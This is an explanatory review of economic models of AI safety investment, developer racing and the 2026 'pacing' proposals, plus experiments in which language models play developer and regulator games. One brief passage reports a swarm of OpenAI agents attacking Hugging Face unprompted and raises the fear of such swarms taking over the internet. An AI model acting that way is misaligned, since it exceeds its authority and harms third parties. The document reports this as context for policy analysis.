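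Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. In this example, it wastes money but doesn't reduce safety, because every firm still reaches its target. A provider invests less if it charges by use than if it charges a flat subscription.

Competition between the firms tends to push their safety targets above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but it ignores their losses when it sets its target. Suppose there are five firms, accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the data, and the similarity of the firms' products, γ, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firms' target is then about 53% higher than the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

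More competitors don't always make products safer. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. With enough firms, the provider may find it worthwhile to do so much safety work that no firm adds any, and total safety then rises with the number of firms.

The level of safety work that is best for the industry isn't necessarily best for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes consumers' gains from cheaper products but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them. An appendix adds this harm. Safety work lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, and accidents that no training can prevent become more common. If those accidents do enough harm, the best amount of safety work could be smaller than under the main measure.

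### Why only one of the models backfires

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for finished products changes nothing if it is below the firms' target. A higher minimum makes the products safer and never leads the provider to do less on safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their use of quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

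The reason is probably the bargaining rather than competition. In Tsoy's approximation, a firm's safety work doesn't depend on how much its rivals do, and the argument against backfiring would work equally well with a single firm. Laufer and colleagues also include bargaining, but in their model the two sides settle the split before the provider starts work, and they share only revenue, so the provider loses nothing when the firm has to spend more on safety, unless the firm gives up. In Tsoy's model, the two sides settle the fee after the provider has done its work. The fee depends on what the firm will have left after paying for its own work, so a provider that does less earns a lower fee.

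Changing only the fee in the earlier example stops the floor from backfiring. Suppose the firm collects all the revenue and pays the provider half of what remains after the firm's safety costs. Without a floor, the firm adds 0.5 and the provider 0.25, so the provider gets (0.75 − 0.25)/2 − 0.0625, or 0.1875. With a floor of 0.74 for the product, if the provider added nothing, the firm would spend 0.5476 to reach the floor, and the provider would get (0.74 − 0.5476)/2, or about 0.096. The provider does better by continuing to add 0.25.

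The firms' habit of filling gaps voluntarily would not be enough by itself. If the provider in Tsoy's model did all the safety work and received a fixed share of revenue, a floor slightly below the existing level could let it stop doing that work and leave it to the firms, as in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

Real contracts may resemble either paper's model. A firm that agrees to share revenue for several years, before it has seen the provider's next model, is in the position Laufer and colleagues describe. A large customer that examines a finished model and then negotiates is closer to the position Tsoy describes. Many small firms just pay the listed price. Neither paper has data on whether providers charge less for models that leave their customers with more safety work.

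### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy's comparison of fines and subsidies, mentioned earlier, also covers two kinds of minimum standard:

| Policy | Safety of the products | Profits and adoption | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for products | rises if the standard is above the firms' target | a strict standard lowers profits, and firms may stop using the model | enforcement |
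| Audited minimum for the provider's model | rises only if the minimum alone takes products past the firms' target | a moderate minimum can raise the industry's profits; a strict one may drive the provider out | audits |
| Higher fines for accidents | rises | profits fall, which may slow adoption | enforcement |
| Subsidy for safety work | rises if the right side receives it | profits rise | the subsidy |

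More safety work by the provider does not necessarily make products safer, so the second row is easy to misread. In the example with eight firms, suppose an audit forces the provider to collect 16 units of data. Each firm then cuts its own data from 8 units to 6, and its product is exactly as safe as before. The firms gain 8 after paying higher fees, and the provider loses 4. If the regulator acted only on the provider, it would have to demand more than 100 units to make the products safer. Laufer and colleagues get a different result for a floor on the provider, because their downstream firm adds the same amount however safe the model already is.

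A subsidy has to go to the side whose work determines how safe the product ends up, which is the firms while they are filling a gap. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the data, halving the price of data for the firms raises their target by about 41%, from 10 units to 14. A subsidy for the provider would mostly replace work the firms already do, although it could reduce the waste described above. The government could recover part of the cost of that subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

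Raising fines for accidents enough to double the costs that safety training can reduce would also raise the target by 41%. If the government moves part of a fine from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and both safety and profits stay the same. This assumes that the provider and each firm can also bargain over the firm's safety work, and that both can pay, which a small firm may be unable to do.

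A new fine on the provider, on top of the existing ones, gives the provider and the firms that build on its model more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the whole business less profitable. If much of the fine is for accidents that no training could have prevented, the second effect can be larger, and safety work falls.

All these comparisons assume perfect enforcement, so they leave out the regulator's temptation to skip inspections. They also cover only ordinary errors, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. A firm makes up for safety work its provider doesn't do because it expects to pay for frequent, fairly small accidents. It has much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

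A firm that builds on a provider's model may not be able to prevent harm, because it can hardly test the underlying model for dangers such as help with making weapons. If only the provider can do that work, a minimum safety standard for the finished product doesn't let the provider pass it on to the firm. If the provider left the work undone, the firm would have to withdraw the product, and the provider would lose the sale.

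In both models, downstream firms can only add to safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can also weaken its safeguards, especially if the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A provider that expects this could have less reason to build the safeguards.

### What a two-by-two table leaves out

Without regulation, the chain in Laufer and colleagues' model is a prisoner's dilemma if each side can choose only between 0.25 and 0.5. Nobody could predict from a table of those two choices that the weak floor would backfire, because the provider's best response to that floor is to add nothing, which isn't one of them.

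The order of moves matters too, so adding a third row would not be enough. If the provider and the firm had to choose at the same time, the floor of 0.49 would have no effect. Each would still do best by adding 0.25 if it expected the other to do so. The floor backfires because the provider moves first and leaves a gap that the firm has to fill to sell anything. In that respect the regulated chain resembles the game of chicken, where the first mover can leave the work to the other player.

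The table also treats the payoffs as given, but a provider and its customers negotiate them. Two chains with the same technology and the same floor can respond differently because one shares revenue and the other bargains over profit. A table for one provider and one firm also can't show the waste in Tsoy's example, which arises because the provider's data helps eight firms that each negotiate separately.

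## The 2026 proposal that developers slow down together

Requiring developers to test each model does not limit how soon the next one comes out. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that development had become too fast for safety work to keep up. A developer that slows down, like one that tests thoroughly, may lose customers to a rival that carries on at full speed.

### From pausing alone to slowing down together

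Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow AI down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of such a slowdown, puts the number of signatories at 1,386.

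Anthropic's chief executive made his own case in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to control the results. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

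1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls this "pacing", and says it doesn't mean halting the training of models. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The heads of OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan without endorsing all of it. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the evaluators a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports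 that xAI's Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

### What the companies had done by December

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators work under stricter terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

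On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025, so the existence of these reviews is little evidence of what the new access has added.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own task. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

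The assessors have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff OpenAI hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. (These details come from an NPR story, reproduced by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker promise it made in the White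 House accord.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic, on its own, also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

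### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government's help. Their model works as follows:

- Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A year at speed 1 adds one unit to its capability.
- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with.
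- The frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead. While the frontier is above the threshold, both companies run the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.
- One more unit of capability raises a company's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β.

Racing means developing at speed 1. Pacing along the threshold means developing at speed g, which carries no risk.

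In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose the two companies are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year, which is the growth rate of joint profit. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs each company (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and removes a yearly risk of λ, so both prefer it when

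λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and joint growth of 10%, the cutoff is 5% a year. If companies discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times a company's current yearly profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ) times current profit, which is 14.3 times if the risk λ is 2% a year and 9.1 times if it is 6%.

Companies that expect to grow quickly need much more reason to slow down. If racing doubled joint profits every year, a continuous growth rate of 69%, the cutoff would be about 35% a year. That figure is exaggerated because the model assumes that the growth never ends. But companies in a fast-growing industry could still prefer to race despite a risk that most people would find alarming.

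A faster threshold has the opposite effect. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoff from 5% to 2%, because companies give up less growth when safety work moves nearly as fast as they do. Funding safety research could therefore make a slowdown easier to agree on, in addition to any direct effect on safety.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

Two companies that would both be better off pacing may still race, as in any prisoner's dilemma. To see what Fudenberg and Koh add, first suppose that each company has to fix its speed for good at the start, either 1 or g. With α = 15%, β = 5% and the other numbers as before, their profit formula gives these payoffs, in multiples of current yearly profit:

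| Yearly risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.2 | 10 | 14.3 | 6.9 | deadlock |
| 6% | 11.8 | 10 | 9.1 | 5.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 8.0 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | stag hunt |

The game changes from a deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma when the risk reaches 5%, and to a stag hunt when it reaches 7.5%, which is (1 − g)α.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can change speed at any time and immediately observe each other's capability. A company that starts racing gains almost nothing if its rival immediately does the same, so T falls to P. A company that was pacing hardly loses anything, because it can respond before it has fallen behind, so S rises to P. With a risk of 6%, racing then yields 9.1 instead of 11.8, so mutual pacing, which yields 10, becomes an equilibrium.

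So the condition for pacing to be an equilibrium turns out to be the same as the condition for both companies to prefer it, λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). That is a result of the model, and it depends on each company seeing what the other does. The full result has three regions. The percentages are for the example:

| Yearly risk | Equilibrium | Closest standard game |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β), here 5% | racing | deadlock |
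| between the two cutoffs | racing and pacing | stag hunt |
| above (1 − g)α, here 7.5% | pacing | none; a leader slows down whatever its rival does |

The low-risk region is a deadlock, because each company gets more when both race than when both pace. Each can guarantee itself at least the payoff from both racing by choosing to race, so neither would agree to pace permanently for less. Better communication or more trust can't change that. People outside the companies may still want a slowdown, since the model counts only lost profits as a cost of disaster. A government would have to impose it, and in the example with a 2% risk, that would cost each company the equivalent of 4.3 years of current profit.

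In the middle region, either outcome can last, so each company's decision depends on what it expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, one company starts slightly ahead, on the threshold. Racing is worth 0.345 times its initial yearly profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, and the same formulas give it 0.370 if both pace from then on. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to follow. Slowing down risks little here because the leader loses only a small lead and can start racing again.

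When the risk is above the upper cutoff, a company that is ahead and on the threshold does better to slow down even if its rival never will. It gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth but avoids a larger risk until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone at least postpones the harm here, whereas in the RAND model of two racing countries, a country that held back alone prevented none.

When two companies are exactly level, neither can slow the frontier alone, because the other still pushes it forward. Fudenberg and Koh rule out universal racing in the high-risk region because they require each strategy to be a best response in every position, including those where one company has pulled ahead. A company that planned to race forever would abandon the plan once it was in the lead.

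The same reasoning offers some support for Anthropic's change of policy in February, because a developer that pauses alone reduces the risk only if it has a lead. But a developer that needs a large lead before it will pause may find that lead too valuable to give up. In the example with a 6% risk, a leader on the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is less than about 2.4 years of work at full speed.

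So far the companies have started at the threshold. If they are already above it, as Amodei's worries suggest, pacing begins with a complete pause while safety catches up. The risk continues during the pause because the existing models remain in use. In the example, two evenly matched companies facing a 6% risk prefer pausing to racing only if safety needs less than about 11 months to catch up. If the risk is 10%, they accept a pause of up to about three years and three months. Companies that delay slowing down for too long could therefore come to prefer racing.

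### Progress that a rival can't see

Developers use their best models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of an advance only later. Fudenberg and Koh add to the model a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models produce profits and risks. With this lag, a company can race in secret for L years. If g = 0.5 and the lag is six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed before its rival finds out.

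Pacing can then fail even though both companies prefer it. Between the two cutoffs, it is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough, and the limit depends on how much companies gain at each other's expense. With α = 15%, β = 5% and a risk of 6%, pacing is an equilibrium for any lag up to 4.9 years, so secrecy would hardly matter. If α = 60% and β = 50%, joint growth is still 10%, but most of what a company gains from getting ahead comes from its rival. The longest lag that permits pacing then falls to less than five months.

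Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could solve this problem by tracking a developer's internal progress. If an evaluator revealed that progress within a month, pacing would again be an equilibrium in the second example. Evaluators can do less in the other two regions, because companies race when the risk is low even if they can see everything, and pacing is an equilibrium at any lag when the risk is high. Better information alone also doesn't get two companies out of a race they have already started, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk with a lag of any length.

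The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI examine safety practices, incidents and whether models behave as intended, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a company needs to know how capable its rival's unreleased systems are. The developer could also speed up after a six-week visit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI later released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed over time. This comes closer to what Fudenberg and Koh have in mind, provided that the data cover unreleased models and appear regularly.

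Musk's suggestion that companies continue their research but withhold the results would lengthen the lag. Withholding results could protect the public from misuse of new models, but it would also let each company build a lead that its rivals discover too late. Rivals that expect this have a reason to speed up.

Quick detection also risks false alarms. In one version of the pacing equilibrium, each company responds to any departure by racing forever, so a mistaken report that a rival had sped up would start the race that everyone wanted to avoid. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies never make such mistakes. Real companies would need a way to check an alarm before acting on it, and a milder response than permanent racing.

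### Promises with penalties

An agreement with penalties relies less on fast reactions. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add the binding agreements mentioned earlier to their race model. An agreement takes effect only if both developers sign it, and a developer that signs and then acts unsafely can be slowed down as a penalty.

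Suppose that unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the risk of disaster is 50%, and the prize is so large that other income hardly matters. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers get 0.5 each, in the units used earlier, and two unsafe ones get 0.375 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.

A developer that is willing to sign but acts unsafely when its rival refuses gets 0.375 against that rival instead of 0. The conditional offer therefore removes the fear of being the only careful one. It doesn't remove greed, because a developer could still sign and then cheat. If an outside institution slows the cheating developer by more than 0.5, that developer loses the race to the safe one.

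The other developer can also be the one to punish the cheat, but doing so slows its own work. Suppose punishing stops the punisher completely and cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The cheat still wins, but it takes three times as long, and its payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 it would have received by keeping its promise. The punisher gets nothing, which is a good reason to have an institution impose the penalty instead.

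If the risk is only 10%, two unsafe developers get 0.675 each, so they prefer not to sign, and nobody punishes them. In the dilemma region, Han and colleagues find that agreements lead to more safety than punishment alone.

The promises of September 2026 lacked most of these features. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators didn't depend on anyone else's, so a rival lost nothing by refusing to match it. Altman did match it, but he set no penalty for falling short and didn't define what an employee can see. People can therefore disagree about whether OpenAI has broken its promise, and any institution would have had to settle that question before punishing the company.

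Amodei relies on a softer incentive. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He writes in his second essay that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. If he is right, skilled workers give careful developers a hiring advantage, which raises S as well as R. This incentive probably works better for practices that candidates can observe, such as publishing risk reports, than for limits on the speed of secret research. A developer that attracts the best researchers by being careful may also end up developing faster.

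### Objections from both sides

Some critics think Anthropic's slowdown is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and likens Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 to about 85 kilometres per hour. Häggström assumes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. If each wait lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the total would be 12 to 18 months.

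Whether that is enough depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a generation takes four months at full speed, a 14-day wait slows development by at most about 10%, and a 90-day wait by at most 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research. In the example with g = 0.5, companies have to halve their speed to stay on the threshold, so even the 90-day wait would not be enough.

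Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and that careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or would notice if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects because rivals might continue, which an agreement could address, or because he believes pausing is worse for everybody.

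Other critics see the proposal as a plan to protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers, which can afford large legal teams, lets them write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could stop a model, according to Freedom Bunker.

The waiting period itself is a weak barrier to newcomers. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is behind could catch up at full speed. Followers do the same in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader gives up its advantage. The objection is stronger against compulsory audits and evaluators, because a small company would find their fixed costs harder to bear. A newcomer that had caught up would also face the waiting period just when it was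 ready to overtake. A waiting period written into law leaves officials less discretion than a general power to stop models would, though the option to extend it restores some of that discretion.

Amodei says a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. These terms would prevent the largest developers from using a weak federal law to avoid stricter state laws or lawsuits. They don't address the worry that those developers would have more influence than anyone else over what the federal law requires.

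A joint slowdown could also break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The pacing model shows why the prohibition is reasonable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so that both companies earn more when both advance. If β were larger, progress would mostly intensify competition, and both companies would gain from slowing down even if AI carried no risk, just as members of a cartel gain from limiting output. An outsider couldn't tell from the agreement alone whether the companies wanted to prevent a disaster or to avoid competing.

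A speed limit set by law makes a private agreement unnecessary, and courts and voters can examine the reasons for it. A developer can also slow down without any agreement with competitors, as Anthropic has. But passing a law takes time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to work together on voluntary standards in the meantime. The closer such standards come to limiting the speed of research, the more they would need the government's approval.

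The last objection is that foreign developers would not slow down. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the Americans slowed to half speed while the Chinese continued at full speed, that gap would close in one to two years. If the Americans paused completely, it would close in 6 to 12 months. Until the gap closes, the slowdown reduces the risk because American companies still have the most advanced models. After that, it works only if Chinese developers slow down too.

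Amodei proposes slowing the followers as well, by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. If this held Chinese developers to three quarters of full speed, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last two to four years at the slower American pace. That would leave more time for safety research and for negotiations with China, the third step of his plan. But if China regarded the restrictions as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, it could be less willing to agree to a common speed limit or to let anyone verify its compliance.

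## Language models put in the roles of developer and regulator

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on real AI companies and governments, and people playing for small sums in a laboratory are a rough substitute, so some researchers have asked large language models to play the parts. A model can play thousands of games cheaply and can respond to situations described in words or in tables of numbers. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, add that private organisations may use models to help draft rules for AI, so it is useful to know what the models would recommend.

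These experiments directly show only what a particular model recommends when given a particular prompt. They are evidence about institutions only if institutions would choose as the model does. There are no records of companies or regulators playing the same games, so the closest available comparison is with people. The experiments also can't reveal what a real developer stands to gain or lose, because someone has to write the payoffs into the prompt.

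### One risk, several games

In the largest of these studies, a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, also wrote the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues had already used it to match the 604 strategic risks in their catalogue to six standard games, with an average of three games per risk. The six games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt, two games in which the players need to make matching choices, and one with no conflict.

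GPT-5.1 matched 501 of the 604 risks to the prisoner's dilemma and 485 to the stag hunt, so at least 382 (63%) matched both. This is partly because it was instructed to be generous. But the two games need different remedies, so anyone who calls a situation a prisoner's dilemma should say which facts about the payoffs rule out a stag hunt.

Cobben and colleagues treated deadlock as a variation on the prisoner's dilemma, so they left it off the list of games GPT-5.1 could choose from. The numbers therefore don't measure how often two developers would prefer that neither of them tests.

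GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each match, choosing payoffs to fit the game, and discarded those it classified as unrealistic or unclear. That left 1,535 scenarios, of which 490 are prisoner's dilemmas. This shows that a model can write prisoner's dilemmas about many AI risks, but not that the risks have those payoffs. The scenarios are much less ambiguous than the catalogue. Two members of the research team separately classified 30 of them from the text alone and agreed on 26.

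In one scenario, the chief machine-learning officer of a company called NovaMind is about to launch a system that will manage power grids. The officer can rush the launch or delay it to finish the safety work, and a rival, Chronos AI, has the same choice. If only one company rushes, it wins the market (T), while the officer who delayed takes the blame for being too cautious and may lose much of the team (S). If both delay, they split the market (R), and if both rush, they cause failures and a regulatory crackdown (P).

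Small changes to the story would produce a different game. If customers refused to buy a system that hadn't been fully checked, rushing alone could be worth less than delaying together, which would make the game a stag hunt. If the failures hurt NovaMind more than losing the market to Chronos would, the game would be chicken.

Regulators are only part of the background here. The officer expects them to standardise on whichever system spreads first. The other examples Cobben and colleagues print also involve equals, such as two defence ministers or two psychiatrists. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their symmetric games leave out inspection games, so the results are more informative about rival developers than about a developer and its regulator.

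### What 15 models advised

Each of 15 models read each side's version of every scenario and recommended a choice for that side, without seeing its recommendation for the other side. Cobben and colleagues counted a pair of choices as a success if it produced the highest total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | Success, average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
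| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Matching, no preference between options | 180 | 80% |
| Matching, each prefers a different option | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |
| All | 1,535 | 61% |

(The EuroSafeAI Lab gives slightly different figures on its website, 62% overall and 44% for the prisoner's dilemma, from an earlier version with 2,009 scenarios.)

Individual models differed widely from the averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. The newest of the 15 models date from late 2025, so their successors may well behave differently.

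A high score in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't make a model a good adviser to a single company, because success requires each side to turn down a higher payoff. When Claude 4.5 Opus advised one side and a different model advised the other, its success rate in these scenarios was 44 percentage points lower on average. Claude nearly always recommended cooperation, so when only one side cooperated, it was usually Claude's client.

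The story affects the models' choices as much as the payoffs do. When the models saw only a payoff table with two unnamed actions, both sides defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas, and Claude 4.5 Opus went from almost always cooperating to almost never. One possible reason is that the stories mention patients, voters and other outsiders who would suffer, while the table contains only the two players' payoffs, so a model that gives weight to outsiders loses a reason to cooperate when the story is removed. Another possible reason is that the models recognise the table as a textbook problem and give the textbook answer.

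### Five ways to change the advice

Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions on six of the models by adding a few sentences to each scenario. Each intervention names a target choice, the action one side takes in an outcome that is good and reasonably fair for both sides.

| Intervention | What the added sentences tell the model |
|---|---|
| Message | the other side says it will make its target choice |
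| Contract | the other side is legally bound to make its target choice |
| Penalties | both sides have signed a contract, and you will pay if you don't make your target choice |
| Side payment | the other side will pay you to make your target choice |
| Mediator | an independent expert recommends your target choice |

All five raised the success rate, which was 62% without them. The mediator raised it most, by 31 percentage points, and contracts least, by 3. But in the game of chicken, the share of scenarios in which both sides made the aggressive choice and crashed rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

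Messages and contracts change what a player expects the other to do without changing its own payoffs. In a stag hunt that is enough, because a player that expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating. In chicken, a player that expects the other to give way does best by going straight ahead, so the models were responding correctly to what they had read. But both sides had read the same thing, so both had reason to go straight ahead, which is the worst outcome for each.

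The figure for contracts is therefore partly an artefact. Each side was told that the other was bound to give way, but neither was held to it. A real contract would have forced at least one of them to give way. The result for messages is more realistic, because nothing forces a sender to keep its word. If two developers in a game of chicken each hear that the other intends to test fully, both may decide that they can test less thoroughly.

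The mediator's success should also be interpreted with caution. The added sentences state which choice the model should make and describe the expert as independent and respected. In a prisoner's dilemma, a purely self-interested player would ignore this advice, since defecting still has a higher payoff. One wording of the side payment promises that the target choice will be more profitable than any alternative, which should persuade such a player, yet side payments helped less than the mediator did. The ranking probably reflects how readily models follow advice more than how well mediation would work between companies. A public institute that recommended delaying a release would first have to find out which outcome was best, and then persuade two rivals that it was impartial.

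### A regulator, a developer and a user

Buscemi and colleagues did include a regulator, along with a user and a developer, by adopting the game of Alalawi and colleagues. A single model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, played all three roles. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the study is an early trial of the method rather than a guide to current models.

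In the version with cautious users, who adopt a system only if the regulator has a good record, adoption brings the regulator funding of 4, so enforcement should be worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 but not at 5. These were the most typical outcomes when the game lasted one round:

| | Enforcement costs 0.5 | Enforcement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | adopt, comply, enforce | refuse, violate, don't enforce |
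| GPT-4o | adopt, comply, enforce | mostly adopt, comply, enforce |
| Mistral Large | refuse, violate, don't enforce | refuse, violate, don't enforce |

Each language model's choices matched the theory in one case and contradicted it in the other, and the two models deviated in opposite directions. The cost of enforcement had little effect on either model's choices, although the theory's predictions for the two cases differ because of it.

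When users couldn't see the regulator's record, the two models' behavior reversed. Mistral Large now tended to adopt as the user, comply as the developer and enforce as the regulator, even when enforcement cost 5 and the regulator could have kept its funding without enforcing. GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt as the user. When enforcement costs were high, it tended to refuse even in games where adopting was the dominant choice because a safe system was worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one 0.8.

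So letting users see the regulator's record encouraged trust and compliance when GPT-4o played the roles, but destroyed both when Mistral Large did. If one government had consulted only GPT-4o and another only Mistral Large, they would have received opposite advice. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data, such as public distrust of AI companies, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

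Buscemi and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Mistral Large behaved more alike when they played ten rounds instead of one. With both models, users showed mixed or fairly high trust when they couldn't see the regulator's record, and little when they could. But GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so over the rounds, while Mistral Large's became less cooperative at first and then recovered. Adding a sentence about one player's personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, could also change the outcome. In the setting with cheap enforcement and cautious users, where GPT-4o had cooperated, such a sentence usually made user refusal, developer violation and lax enforcement the most common combination.

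### Models and people in the same race

None of these experiments shows whether the models behave like people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with 340 participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, using the same payoffs and three risk levels. Each model played against copies of itself. Five of the seven are small or fast versions rather than their makers' most capable models.

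The researchers also tried to predict each choice after the first round from five facts, including the opponent's previous move, the gap between the players and the level of risk. The last column shows how much of the prediction depended on the opponent's previous move.

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
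| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% | 7% to 34% |

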